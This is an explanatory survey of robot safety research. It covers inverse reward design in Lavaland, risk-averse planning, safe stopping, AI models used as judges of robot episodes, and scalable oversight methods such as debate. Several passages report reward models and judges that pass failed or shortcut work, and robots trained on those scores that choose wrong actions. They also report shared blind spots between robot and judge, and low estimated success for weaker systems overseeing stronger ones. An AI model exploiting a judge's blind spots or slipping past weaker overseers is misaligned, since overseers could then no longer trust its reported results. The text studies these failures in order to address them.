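Suppose Alice's reward sends the robot over ten cells of dirt and one of grass. If the true weights are −1 for dirt, −3 for grass and *x* for lava, the route's true reward is −10 − 3 + 0 × *x* = −13, whatever *x* is. Her map has no lava, so any other reward she could have written would also have led to a route without it, and *Z*(*w*) doesn't depend on *x* either. Her reward therefore gives the robot no evidence about whether *x* is −100 or 100, even if she wrote down a weight for lava.

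The weight for grass is different. If Alice preferred grass, a reward that made the robot avoid it would have worked badly on her maps, and she would probably have written another one.

A robot's designers might reward it for putting small loose things in the bin while thinking only of rooms that contain wrappers and furniture. A heavy penalty for binning phones would have changed nothing in those rooms, so the robot should be unsure whether the designers would want that penalty.

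### Planning for the worst case

Uncertainty about lava doesn't by itself keep a robot out of it. Suppose a robot reaches a kind of cell it has never seen, and crossing it seems equally likely to be worth +5, 0 or −5. Crossing also saves 0.4 compared with going round. The three values average 0, so crossing comes out 0.4 ahead on average, and a robot that plans using the average will cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that such a robot ignores its uncertainty, because it behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average reward.

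A *risk-averse* robot gives extra weight to bad possibilities. In their version, the robot samples candidate rewards and chooses the route with the best worst case. The worst case for crossing is −5 + 0.4 = −4.6, so the robot goes round. It would cross only if crossing saved more than 5.

#### The worst case depends on the reference point

That calculation set the value of going round to 0 and measured the value of crossing relative to it. The robot could instead set the value of the unseen cell to 0 and measure everything else relative to that. The table shows both choices.

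| Value of the unseen cell | Cross, measured from ordinary ground | Go round, measured from ordinary ground | Cross, measured from the unseen cell | Go round, measured from the unseen cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 5.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −5 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| −5 | −4.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Worst case | −4.6 | 0 | 0.4 | −5 |

In each of the first three rows, the difference between crossing and going round is the same under both measures. The averages don't change either. But when the robot measures from the unseen cell, going round becomes the uncertain option, so a robot that plans for the worst case chooses to cross.

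The designers therefore have to choose a reference point, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three. If the robot's starting position is scored as zero, the robot tends to stay where it is when its estimates vary widely. If the average counts from the training maps are scored as zero, it falls back on routes like those it would have taken in training. The third option compares each route with the others available. The training counts worked best in preliminary tests, and the researchers attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps.

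The initial state of the room is a sensible reference point for a cleaning robot, because leaving a phone on the floor then counts as risk-free. It's a poor reference point if the object is a pill within a toddler's reach, because leaving the pill there also counts as risk-free.

### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in *Lavaland*, a simulated grid where a robot moves one cell at a time. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers compared the share of runs in which a robot using their method entered a lava cell with the share for a robot that followed the written reward literally.

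In the simplest version, the robot could detect each kind of ground directly, including lava. Inverse reward design with worst-case planning reliably kept it out of the lava. In another version, the robot had two sensors whose readings matched for every cell in training but differed for lava, which one classified as the target and the other as grass. A reward based on either sensor would have worked equally well in training, so the cautious robot preferred a target that both sensors classified as one.

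A more realistic version had no lava detector. In each cell, the robot observed 50 noisy numbers whose pattern depended on the kind of ground. The researchers fitted a proxy to 1,000 examples of target, dirt and grass, valued at 1, 0.1 and −0.2. The proxy's value for lava was arbitrary, but the cautious robot still largely avoided it. Rewards that penalised lava's pattern fitted the training map as well as the proxy did, so lava's worst-case reward was low.

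Results were much weaker when a program first classified each cell as dirt, grass or target and the reward depended only on the class. Both the literal and the cautious robots did worse. The program had no class for lava, so it was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target. A cleaning robot whose vision system classifies every object as a wrapper or furniture would have the same difficulty with a phone.

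The worst-case rule also worked much better when the robot looked for the worst value at each step instead of over the whole route. The researchers suggest this is because they used only a sample of candidate rewards. The step-by-step rule needs only one candidate that gives lava a low reward, while the whole-route rule needs a single candidate that captures the worst case for every kind of ground at once.

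The method can fail if no candidate reward is close to the true one. Lavaland's rewards are weighted sums of the features the robot records. If it recorded only each cell's colour, as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum would express what Alice wants. The model also treats her mistakes as random, but a designer who forgets about phones in one room will probably forget about them in the next.

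### What caution costs

A robot that avoids unfamiliar things also avoids good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which their robot would avoid for the same reason it avoids lava. In an office, the loss would mostly be unfinished cleaning. In the earlier example, 30% of objects belong to kinds that nobody has labelled, so a robot that leaves them all alone will leave 15 of the 50 objects it meets each day. People who have to pick those up themselves may make the robot less cautious.

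#### Combining caution with questions

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be the key to using the robot's uncertainty well. In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) has the robot ask such questions and act cautiously until people have answered enough of them. Each question offers several possible rewards and asks which would lead to the best behaviour. An earlier method, which asked such questions about a single environment, came close to the best possible performance after about 50 questions in Liampas's simulations but never fully identified the true reward.

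The newer method collects environments that the robot has met in use into batches and asks the same question about each environment. With ten environments in a batch, one question was enough to identify the reward, but it required ten answers, one for each environment. Two versions with five environments per batch needed 15 and 30 answers. When each new batch introduced features that the robot had never seen, the method needed about 40 answers.

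In the test with new features, cautious planning cut the variance of the robot's rewards almost in half while the robot was unsure what people wanted. But the cautious robot also earned much less reward than one that planned using the average, and caught up only when it was almost certain. Some cautious robots stayed near their starting point and neglected the goal, a problem that Liampas calls *blindness to success*.

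The best of the four cautious rules in these tests subtracted the variance of the possible rewards from their average. For the unseen cell with values of +5, 0 and −5, the variance is (25 + 0 + 25)/3, or about 16.7, so crossing scores 0.4 − 16.7 = −16.3, and the robot goes round. Another rule multiplied the variance by 100 before subtracting it, so crossing would score about −1,666, and the robot would choose a certain loss of 1,000 instead. Liampas warns that a robot too averse to uncertainty could choose a harmful action because its result is certain.

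A program with access to the true reward gave all the answers in these tests. A person would have to imagine how a robot would behave under each list of weights, which Liampas acknowledges is very difficult.

### Finding out without asking

A robot can sometimes manage without the missing answer. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot that is interrupted while rinsing paint out of a dark cloth and later asked to wipe a light-coloured chair. The cloth is folded, so the robot can't see whether any paint remains. It can finish washing the cloth and check it, or take another cloth that it knows is clean.

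A robot can also learn about an object's physical properties by handling it carefully. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated arm that had to push through a group of containers to reach the other side of a table. The containers looked identical but weighed between 0.25 and 5 kg and balanced differently. Tipping one by more than 18 degrees counted as a safety violation.

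The arm moves in steps of one centimetre and measures how far each container tilts. It uses these measurements to predict the risk at nearby positions as an average, μ, with a margin of uncertainty, σ. It moves only where μ + *b*σ is below a safety limit, so a larger *b* makes it more cautious. If it can't find a safe way forward, it gradually lowers *b* to a fixed minimum. The calculation also allows for random variation in the result of each push, and assuming more variation makes the arm more cautious. The table shows the results of 55 trials for each method.

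| Method | Reached the other side safely | Safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison method that ignores random variation | 36% | 51% |
| New method, less variation assumed | 82% | 4% |
| New method, more variation assumed | 76% | 0% |

The two versions of the new method differed by only three successes and two violations, which could easily be due to chance. Shinde and colleagues also ran 425 trials per method with a simulated ground robot that had to avoid hazards such as craters. Allowing *b* to fall when the robot got stuck raised the success rate from 70% to 88%, but violations rose from 7% to 10%.

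A real arm then used the method to move among Pringles cans filled with different amounts of rocks and packing foam. It found a way through two arrangements without tipping any can too far. An arm that headed straight for the goal knocked cans over in both.

The method relies on a container tilting before it falls, which gives the arm a warning it can measure. But nudging a phone doesn't reveal who owns it, and the arm gets no similar warning that dropping it in the bin will cause a loss.

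### Actions that people can undo

A robot can limit the harm from a wrong guess by choosing an action that someone can undo later. Shinde and colleagues use a strict form of this idea in their grid experiments, where the robot enters a position only if it is sure it can get back to its safe starting area. This guarantee no longer holds when the robot pushes objects around, because a moved object can block the way back.

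A cleaning robot could put doubtful items in a box for people to check in the morning. Suppose sorting the box adds a loss of 0.2 per item, and 5% of the wanted items in it never get back to their owners. The earlier losses were 300 for discarding a wanted object and 1 for leaving rubbish on a desk. If *p* is the chance that somebody wants the object, the expected loss from using the box is 0.2 + 0.05 × 300*p* = 0.2 + 15*p*.

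When nobody can answer, the box is the best choice if *p* is between about 0.07% and 5%. The robot should discard the object if *p* is lower, and leave it on a desk if *p* is higher. So the box suits things that are probably rubbish, such as a stray screw. The robot should put a phone on the nearest desk, where its owner is more likely to see it.

The box works only if people sort through it. If a cleaner regularly empties it into the rubbish, it only delays the loss. Even a box that is sorted every morning doesn't help someone who needs their medicine that night. Moving an object can also destroy information. If the robot picks up a chess piece in the middle of a game, returning the piece doesn't restore the game unless someone remembers where it stood.

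The robot also uses the box only for objects it has doubts about, so it would still throw away a hearing aid that it had confidently identified as a sweet. Holding all rubbish for a week before disposal would give owners time to notice that such items are missing and retrieve them. This would take storage space, and food waste would need separate treatment.

### When stopping is unsafe

Tsai and colleagues argue that stopping can be dangerous when a robot in a home doesn't know what to do. Refusing a task doesn't control a movement that has already begun. A sudden stop can throw hot coffee out of a cup, and a robot that lets go can drop its load on someone. If the robot is pulling a lamp whose cord has caught on a pitcher, stopping can leave the cord under tension.

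In one thought experiment, a robot makes two deliveries that are identical except that its container is empty on the first and full of water on the second. On both trips, someone walks in front of the robot and it brakes as it normally would. This does no harm on the first trip, but on the second the water flies out at the person. A gentler stop would avoid both the collision and the spill only if the robot started braking earlier. The robot therefore has to take the load into account before anyone steps in front of it.

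*Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots* (Hynninen and Kyrki, 2026) presents a method for such stops. The method models the liquid as a pendulum and repeatedly calculates the fastest stop that keeps the liquid's surface within a permitted angle. In one test that Tsai and colleagues cite, an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds when the liquid wasn't taken into account, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. Accounting for the liquid lengthened the stop to 0.87 seconds and reduced the tilt to 5.3 degrees. In a mug with a radius of 4 cm, those angles would raise the water at the edge by about 1.6 cm and 0.4 cm.

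The method requires the robot to be moving smoothly enough that the liquid is already level with the container when the emergency begins. The pendulum model also needs the container's shape and the liquid's depth. The robot needs information that its cup is full, because otherwise it has no basis for choosing the slower stop.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety standards for ordinary machines assume that cutting the power makes them safe, but a two-legged robot without power falls over. It has to keep balancing to stand still, so its safety depends on the same software that controls its movement. Ding, Cui and colleagues surrounded a humanoid's workspace with certified safety equipment, including a light curtain that detects when someone enters. Established methods could assess this equipment, but not the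 robot's response to the stop command.

In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to predict whether it can stop without falling. One learned program estimates the probability of a successful stop, and another estimates how close the robot is to an unrecoverable state. The robot tries to stop upright only if both estimates have been favourable over several recent moments. Otherwise it switches to a mode that damps its joints as it falls.

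The stopping program kept the robot upright in 96.4% of 179,650 simulated starts based on recordings of human movement. Success stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres per second and fell at higher speeds. In another 590 simulated trials, the researchers triggered the stop near the moment the second program rated most dangerous. The robot failed in 9 of 510 trials where the peak danger score was low and in 45 of 50 where it was high, so an upright stop was a poor choice in the states rated most dangerous.

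*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes a monitor that continuously checks whether the robot can still stop safely and triggers the stop before a safe stop becomes impossible. This could prevent falls that would happen if the robot waited for a person to press the emergency button.

Tsai and colleagues use the term *safe non-completion* for a task that fails without causing harm. For example, a robot that can't finish delivering a hot drink might put it down away from people. They want evaluations to count such results separately from both harmful failures and unnecessary refusals, so that a robot can't earn a good safety score just by refusing to work. A cleaning robot that becomes unsure whether to throw away a phone it is holding over the bin should put the phone on a desk. It can do this only if its designers have given it a safe place to put things and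 it can still reach that place.

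## Can AI models do the judging instead of people?

An office robot working at night has nobody to ask whether to throw something away, but it can ask an AI model trained on large amounts of text and pictures from the internet. That material includes many examples of people wanting their phones back and discarding wrappers. If the model can predict what the office workers want, the robot needs fewer human judgements before it acts. Developers could also have a model score the room after the robot finishes.

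### Tidying with general knowledge

In *TidyBot*, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) built a robot that picks things up off the floor and puts them where its user wants them. The user types a few examples, such as yellow shirts in the drawer and dark purple shirts in the closet. A version of the language model GPT-3 turns the examples into a rule about light and dark clothes, then applies the rule to new objects. The table gives the model's accuracy in 96 written test scenes.

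| What the language model received | New objects placed correctly |
|---|---|
| No examples | 45.6% |
| The user's examples | 78.5% |
| The examples, which it first condensed into a rule | 91.2% |
| A rule written by a person | 97.5% |

Each scene had 3.5 possible places on average, so random guessing would have scored roughly 30%. Without examples, the model did little better than that because its placements, though sensible, didn't match the particular user's taste.

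The real robot put away 85.0% of 240 objects correctly. Its overhead camera found 92.5% of the objects, an image classifier identified the category of 95.5% of those, and the arm completed 96.2% of its movements. The language model chose the right place for every category it received, so the failures came from locating, classifying or moving objects.

The classifier did well because it had only a few broad categories to choose from, such as "clothing". When it had to choose among the names of all the objects in the tests, its accuracy fell to 52.3%. It also assigns a category to every object, even when none fits.

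In *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning*, Kwon, Hu and colleagues (2023) considered a robot tidying a desk with an elaborate Lego sports car on it. A person would probably leave the car alone, because somebody built it to display. In their system, a language model (GPT-4) writes a question about each object, such as whether the car is made of Lego, and chooses an angle for a close-up photograph. A *vision-language model*, which takes images and text and outputs text, answers the question from the photograph. After up to five rounds, the language model picks one of five ways to tidy the object.

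The researchers tested this on photographs of 308 objects from 70 real surfaces, mostly office desks. Accuracy was 27.7% higher on average than for a version that asked no questions. Close-ups added about 6% over a single picture of the whole scene, a difference that could be due to chance.

Five people chose the best option for each object, and they agreed only 67% of the time on average. Kwon and colleagues then took eight questions that a human annotator and their system had both got wrong in the same way, and found that information about personal preferences improved accuracy by 86% on average. The sample is tiny, but the result fits TidyBot's. General knowledge gives a reasonable answer, but the right one can still depend on the person.

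That knowledge is probably enough for a phone and a candy wrapper in plain view, especially since current language models are several generations newer than the ones in these experiments.

### Tests of household safety

Researchers have since tested how well such models recognise danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first ASIMOV benchmark, which covered common-sense safety for robots, and tested ways to use written "constitutions" of rules to improve the models' answers. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) followed with ASIMOV-2.0, which draws on injury reports from US hospitals. In one example, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The benchmark has 319 written scenes, 287 generated videos, and 164 generated images with a stated limit on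 what the robot can do.

| Task | Result in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Name the likely injury in a written scene, from four choices | 92.3% correct, averaged over GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Judge how an action affects the danger | 74% correct for the best model |
| Judge how severe an injury could be after the action | 66% correct for the best model |
| Find the last moment to prevent an injury in a video, to within half a second | 56% of videos for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
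| Point only to objects that respect the robot's stated limits | Violations in 38.6–75% of cases, depending on the model |

The models were much better at naming a danger in writing than at working out what a particular robot should do about it. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a similar gap in tests where robots' planning programs noticed a hazard but failed to plan around it. Smaller models generally did worse on ASIMOV-2.0, which matters because a robot often needs a fast model that runs on its own computer. All the models improved when they had more time to reason.

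Newer models may score higher. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, Google DeepMind added a further test, ASIMOV-Agentic, when it released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *HomeSafe-Bench* that still images and text are a poor test of whether a model can spot danger while a household robot is moving, and they built a benchmark of unsafe actions to test this.

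ASIMOV-2.0 covers injuries and physical limits. A model could answer every question correctly and still be no help in judging accidents that cause a loss of property but no injury, such as a robot putting someone's phone in a bin.

### Owners, history and hidden connections

A photograph of a folded receipt doesn't show whether its owner has already claimed the expense, so even a better model can't tell from the image. The model can estimate how often people want receipts, which gives the robot a sensible starting value for *p*, the chance that somebody wants the object. The robot still needs to ask the owner or do something cautious, such as putting the receipt on the desk.

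It may also matter who gives the robot an instruction. Tsai and colleagues propose that a household robot should keep its safety requirements separate from its current task and record who may change each one. A guest could then ask the robot to fetch something, but couldn't lift the homeowner's ban on entering a room. This could also stop a guest's "throw all that away" from applying to the host's letters.

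The right answer can depend on an object's history, even when the picture is the same. If a receipt lies beside the wastebasket, somebody may have thrown it and missed, or it may have fallen out of a coat. Tsai and colleagues suggest testing robots with identical final scenes and different histories, such as a paint-stained cloth that somebody has washed, half washed, or only recorded as washed. A robot that treats all three cloths alike is relying on appearance.

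Physical connections between objects cause a different kind of error, as with the lamp cord caught on a glass pitcher. To test for this, Tsai and colleagues would change only whether the cord can pull the pitcher, keeping the request and the positions of both objects the same. If the cord's path is hidden, the robot should look from another side or ask. If it still can't tell, it should move the lamp only in a way that is safe in either case, or leave it where it is.

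#### From knowing a rule to following it

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes how CORE, the safety system mentioned earlier, turns a model's general knowledge into limits on a robot's movement. A vision-language model examines the camera image and writes rules, for example that the area around a wet-floor sign is dangerous. Another program locates the sign, and a map records which patches of floor are safe. A controller then keeps the robot on those patches while changing its planned movement as little as possible.

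In simulation, the researchers compared CORE with two other methods on 60 trials each. In half the trials, the robot's ordinary controller would have taken it somewhere unsafe, such as past a line of traffic cones.

| Method | Success when the planned route was unsafe | Success when the planned route was safe |
|---|---|---|
| CORE | 93.3% | 96.6% |
| Rules written before the robot saw the place | 16.6% | 93.3% |
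| Obstacle avoidance only | 0% | 100% |

The comparison is strong evidence that a model should look at the scene before it writes the rules. But CORE's vision-language model took about four seconds per image, and two of the simulated failures happened because the correct rule came too late.

On a real four-legged robot, CORE succeeded in 26 of the 30 trials mentioned earlier. One of the four failures came from an overcautious rule that blocked a safe route, and the other three came from misplaced boundaries or misidentified objects. Good general knowledge doesn't help if the robot misidentifies what is in front of it, as with the hearing aid that looked like a sweet.

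### AI models as judges of robot episodes

Scoring a finished episode is easier for an AI judge in one respect, because it can see what the robot did. The simplest kind of judge is a general vision-language model with written instructions. For *OSCAR* (2026), a program that predicts video of a robot's actions, researchers gave such a model the task and 32 frames of video. The model returned a verdict of success or failure, a progress score from 0 to 100, and a one-sentence reason.

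Other developers train a judge on labeled episodes. *RoboJev* (2026) starts with a pretrained vision-language model, leaves the part that processes images unchanged, and trains a small addition to the language part on episodes marked as successes or failures.

#### Agreement with people

The AI judge for OSCAR agreed with people on 78 of 100 real-robot clips. It passed 5 of the 50 failures and rejected 17 of the 50 successes.

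Suppose a developer uses the AI model to check 1,000 episodes, 50 of them failures, and people review everything it rejects. At those rates, it would pass 627 successes and 5 failures. That leaves 368 episodes for people to review, of which only 45 are real failures. This would save them nearly two-thirds of the work, and fewer than 1% of the passed episodes would be failures. The estimate assumes that the new failures resemble the ones in the test.

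Model judges can also be too generous. *VLAW* (2026), which presents a method for training robots partly in predicted video, reports that a model passed too many failed episodes when asked for a plain yes or no. Accepting an episode only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced these errors. *RoboReward* (2026) reports more obvious errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robots. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left a drawer closed, and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it.

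#### Wrong places and hidden views

The most detailed comparison, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), tests 27 judges on 1,117 videos of real robots doing 52 tasks. It uses videos chosen to make success easy to misjudge. In some, a robot wipes a table but leaves the stain. In others, it puts an object in the wrong place, or completes a step and then undoes it.

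The best judges ranked whole episodes well. Three of them, including GPT-6.1 Sol, each gave the highest score to the most complete attempt at a task in at least three-quarters of cases, whereas a random choice would pick that attempt in fewer than half.

The models were much worse at noticing mistakes made during a task. General-purpose models often lowered their scores when a robot dropped an object. When it put an object in the wrong place, they lowered their scores hardly more often than at other moments, and no specialised judge caught more than half of these mistakes. Liang and colleagues explain that a drop looks like a setback, whereas a wrong placement looks like progress unless the judge checks the destination against the instruction.

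A phone going into a bin looks like progress too, and an instruction such as "clean the floor" doesn't specify where phones go.

More than a third of the benchmark's single-camera views gave only partial or insufficient evidence of the result, and none of the judges had a way to report this. When Liang and colleagues showed them pairs of images with no evidence about the task, most still reported progress. A developer who wants a judge to flag a hidden bin would have to add "can't tell" to its possible answers and test whether it uses that answer correctly.

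#### Unfamiliar failures and exploited judges

An AI judge trained on labelled episodes can reject only the kinds of failed ending its examples cover, unless it also checks the result against the instruction. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, found that three leading reward models for robots gave high scores to unsafe actions, poor work and shortcuts that human evaluators would penalise. They blame the training data, which consist mostly of successes because developers often filter out or withhold their robots' failures. Including even modest amounts of real bad behaviour in the training data improved agreement with people.

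Developers could therefore add clips of phones going into bins. This would help with phones, but somebody has to think of each kind of mistake or wait for a robot to make it.

A judge's mistakes matter more when a robot trains on its scores, so a judge may be good enough to choose among finished attempts and still be unsafe as a reward. Robometer was among the better judges for picking out completed episodes in the tests by Liang and colleagues, but using it as the reward model made a robot arm open the wrong drawer more often in the experiment described earlier. Luo and colleagues found the same effect with a different judge, RoboReward-8B.

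### A language model in place of the householder

Some researchers use a language model to play the person whose home the robot is tidying. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, studied robots that move things before anyone asks, for example by putting out a cereal bowl before breakfast. Earlier studies compared the robot's actions with a record of what somebody did, and that record can't change when the robot moves the bowl somewhere unexpected.

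Patel and Chernova therefore used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to simulate a user who reacts to the robot. The model received the day's events and the user's planned actions for the next two hours, and either accepted the robot's action, undid it, or moved the object to where the user needed it. The researchers also tried a simpler scripted user, who followed the planned routine and fetched objects from wherever the robot had left them.

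The table compares GAP, the paper's own method, with two earlier methods. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the robot does unwanted things or misses wanted ones. Work saved is the net reduction in the user's actions, so a negative number means the robot created work.

| Method | F1, fixed record | F1, scripted user | F1, language-model user | Work saved, scripted user | Work saved, language-model user |
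|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.264 | 0.216 | 16.6% | 2.1% |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.296 | 0.002 | 20.3% | −159.9% |
| GAP | – | 0.452 | 0.388 | 30.8% | 17.7% |

Both earlier methods did far worse once the user could react, so testing on fixed records had greatly overstated their performance. But results also vary between simulated users. STREAK cuts the scripted user's work by a fifth but more than doubles the language-model user's. Only tests with real people can show which result is closer to the truth, and Patel and Chernova call for user studies to check their simulation.

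A simulated householder is also poor at detecting lost property. The language model responds to recorded routines and to objects that the robot has moved, so it will not detect a missing earring unless a developer has written one into the household.

### When robot and judge make the same mistake

If an AI judge checks a robot's work, the share of mistakes that nobody notices is

P(robot wrong) × P(judge misses it, given that the robot is wrong)

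Suppose a robot wrongly discards one object in 1,000, and a judge reviews each object before anyone empties the bin. If the judge misses 10% of these mistakes, one object in 10,000 is lost. If the judge uses the same image program as the robot, and so mistakes the same hearing aids for sweets, it might miss 90% of them, and nine objects in 10,000 would be lost. If both judges are right about everything else, both agree with a careful person on more than 99.9% of objects, so a developer who measured only overall agreement would see almost no difference between them.

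A robot and a judge can share mistakes even if different teams built them. Robometer and RoboReward-8B both rewarded choosing the wrong drawer. In an example from Jindal and colleagues, a robot's simple gripper can't hold objects whose off-centre weight would make them swing round. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, from three competing companies, all chose an unsafe place to grip the object, so a vote among the three would have approved it.

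Using the same model for the robot and the user doesn't guarantee agreement, though. Patel and Chernova also had GPT-4o mini both control the robot directly and play the user. The simulated user undid so many of the robot's actions that the net work saved was −174.5%. The user had information that the robot lacked, including what the person planned to do next.

A judge is more useful if it has evidence that the robot didn't have. Tsai and colleagues warn that a robot's planner, safety monitor and controller can each work as designed and still fail together if all three rely on the same outdated picture of the room. Extra cameras can help provide the missing evidence. Liang and colleagues tested five judges that accept several views separately, and all five did better with a poor main view plus two others than with one good view.

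To identify the owner of a receipt, the judge would need something like a lost-property log rather than another camera. Otherwise, developers would need people to review a random sample of the discarded objects, including those the robot and the judge agreed about.

### Results that people cannot judge even with time

A person who knows the relevant facts can judge a cleaned room. Some results are too complex for a person to judge alone, such as the complete wiring plan for a hospital or a very large control program written by an AI system. Researchers have proposed using AI systems to help people judge such work.

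In *recursive reward modelling*, people first train an AI assistant on a task they can judge, such as checking a single electrical circuit. They then use that assistant to help them judge a harder task, such as planning one floor of a hospital, and train another system on those judgements. They repeat this until they can evaluate the design of the whole hospital. The method assumes that judging a result, with help, is easier than producing it, and that errors stay small from one step to the next. If each step preserved 95% of the correct judgements, and nothing repaired the rest, five steps would preserve 77%.

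In *debate*, two AI systems argue for different answers, a person decides which made the better case, and training rewards the winner. One system might claim that a wiring plan is safe, and the other that a particular cable is too thin. The person then has to check one cable instead of the whole plan. Supporters of debate hope that a false claim will be harder to defend than a true one, because the opponent can point to its weakest part. Debate works less well if both systems miss the same problems, because neither will raise them.

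Researchers can't measure whether these methods work on questions that nobody can answer, so they use questions that experts can answer but the participants can't. The participants work with an AI system, and the researchers compare their answers with the experts'. Bowman and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment in 2022, with exam questions and questions about long texts. Participants who could consult an unreliable language model did better than the model alone and better than they did without it.

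Later results give reasons for caution. In 2025, Engels estimated how often a weaker system could successfully oversee one rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale, a gap at which the stronger player in chess would be expected to score about 91%. The estimates allowed for a chain of intermediate systems, each overseeing the next. The estimated success rates were 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game of hidden roles), 10.0% in a task about finding deliberately hidden flaws in code, and 9.4% in a war game. They were lower still for larger gaps. These figures are rough because they come from curves fitted to games between existing models, but they suggest that success depends heavily on the task.

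Researchers have tried these methods mostly on text, code and games, and hardly at all on robots. Liang and colleagues sort 114 methods for judging robots into five families, by whether they estimate success, progress, preference, future value or a mixture. None of the families covers debate or recursive reward modelling.

Debate might help with judging some physical results. For example, one system could point to the moment in a video when a lamp's cord begins to pull on a pitcher. Debate would help much less with the folded receipt, because neither system would have information about whether the owner still needs it.
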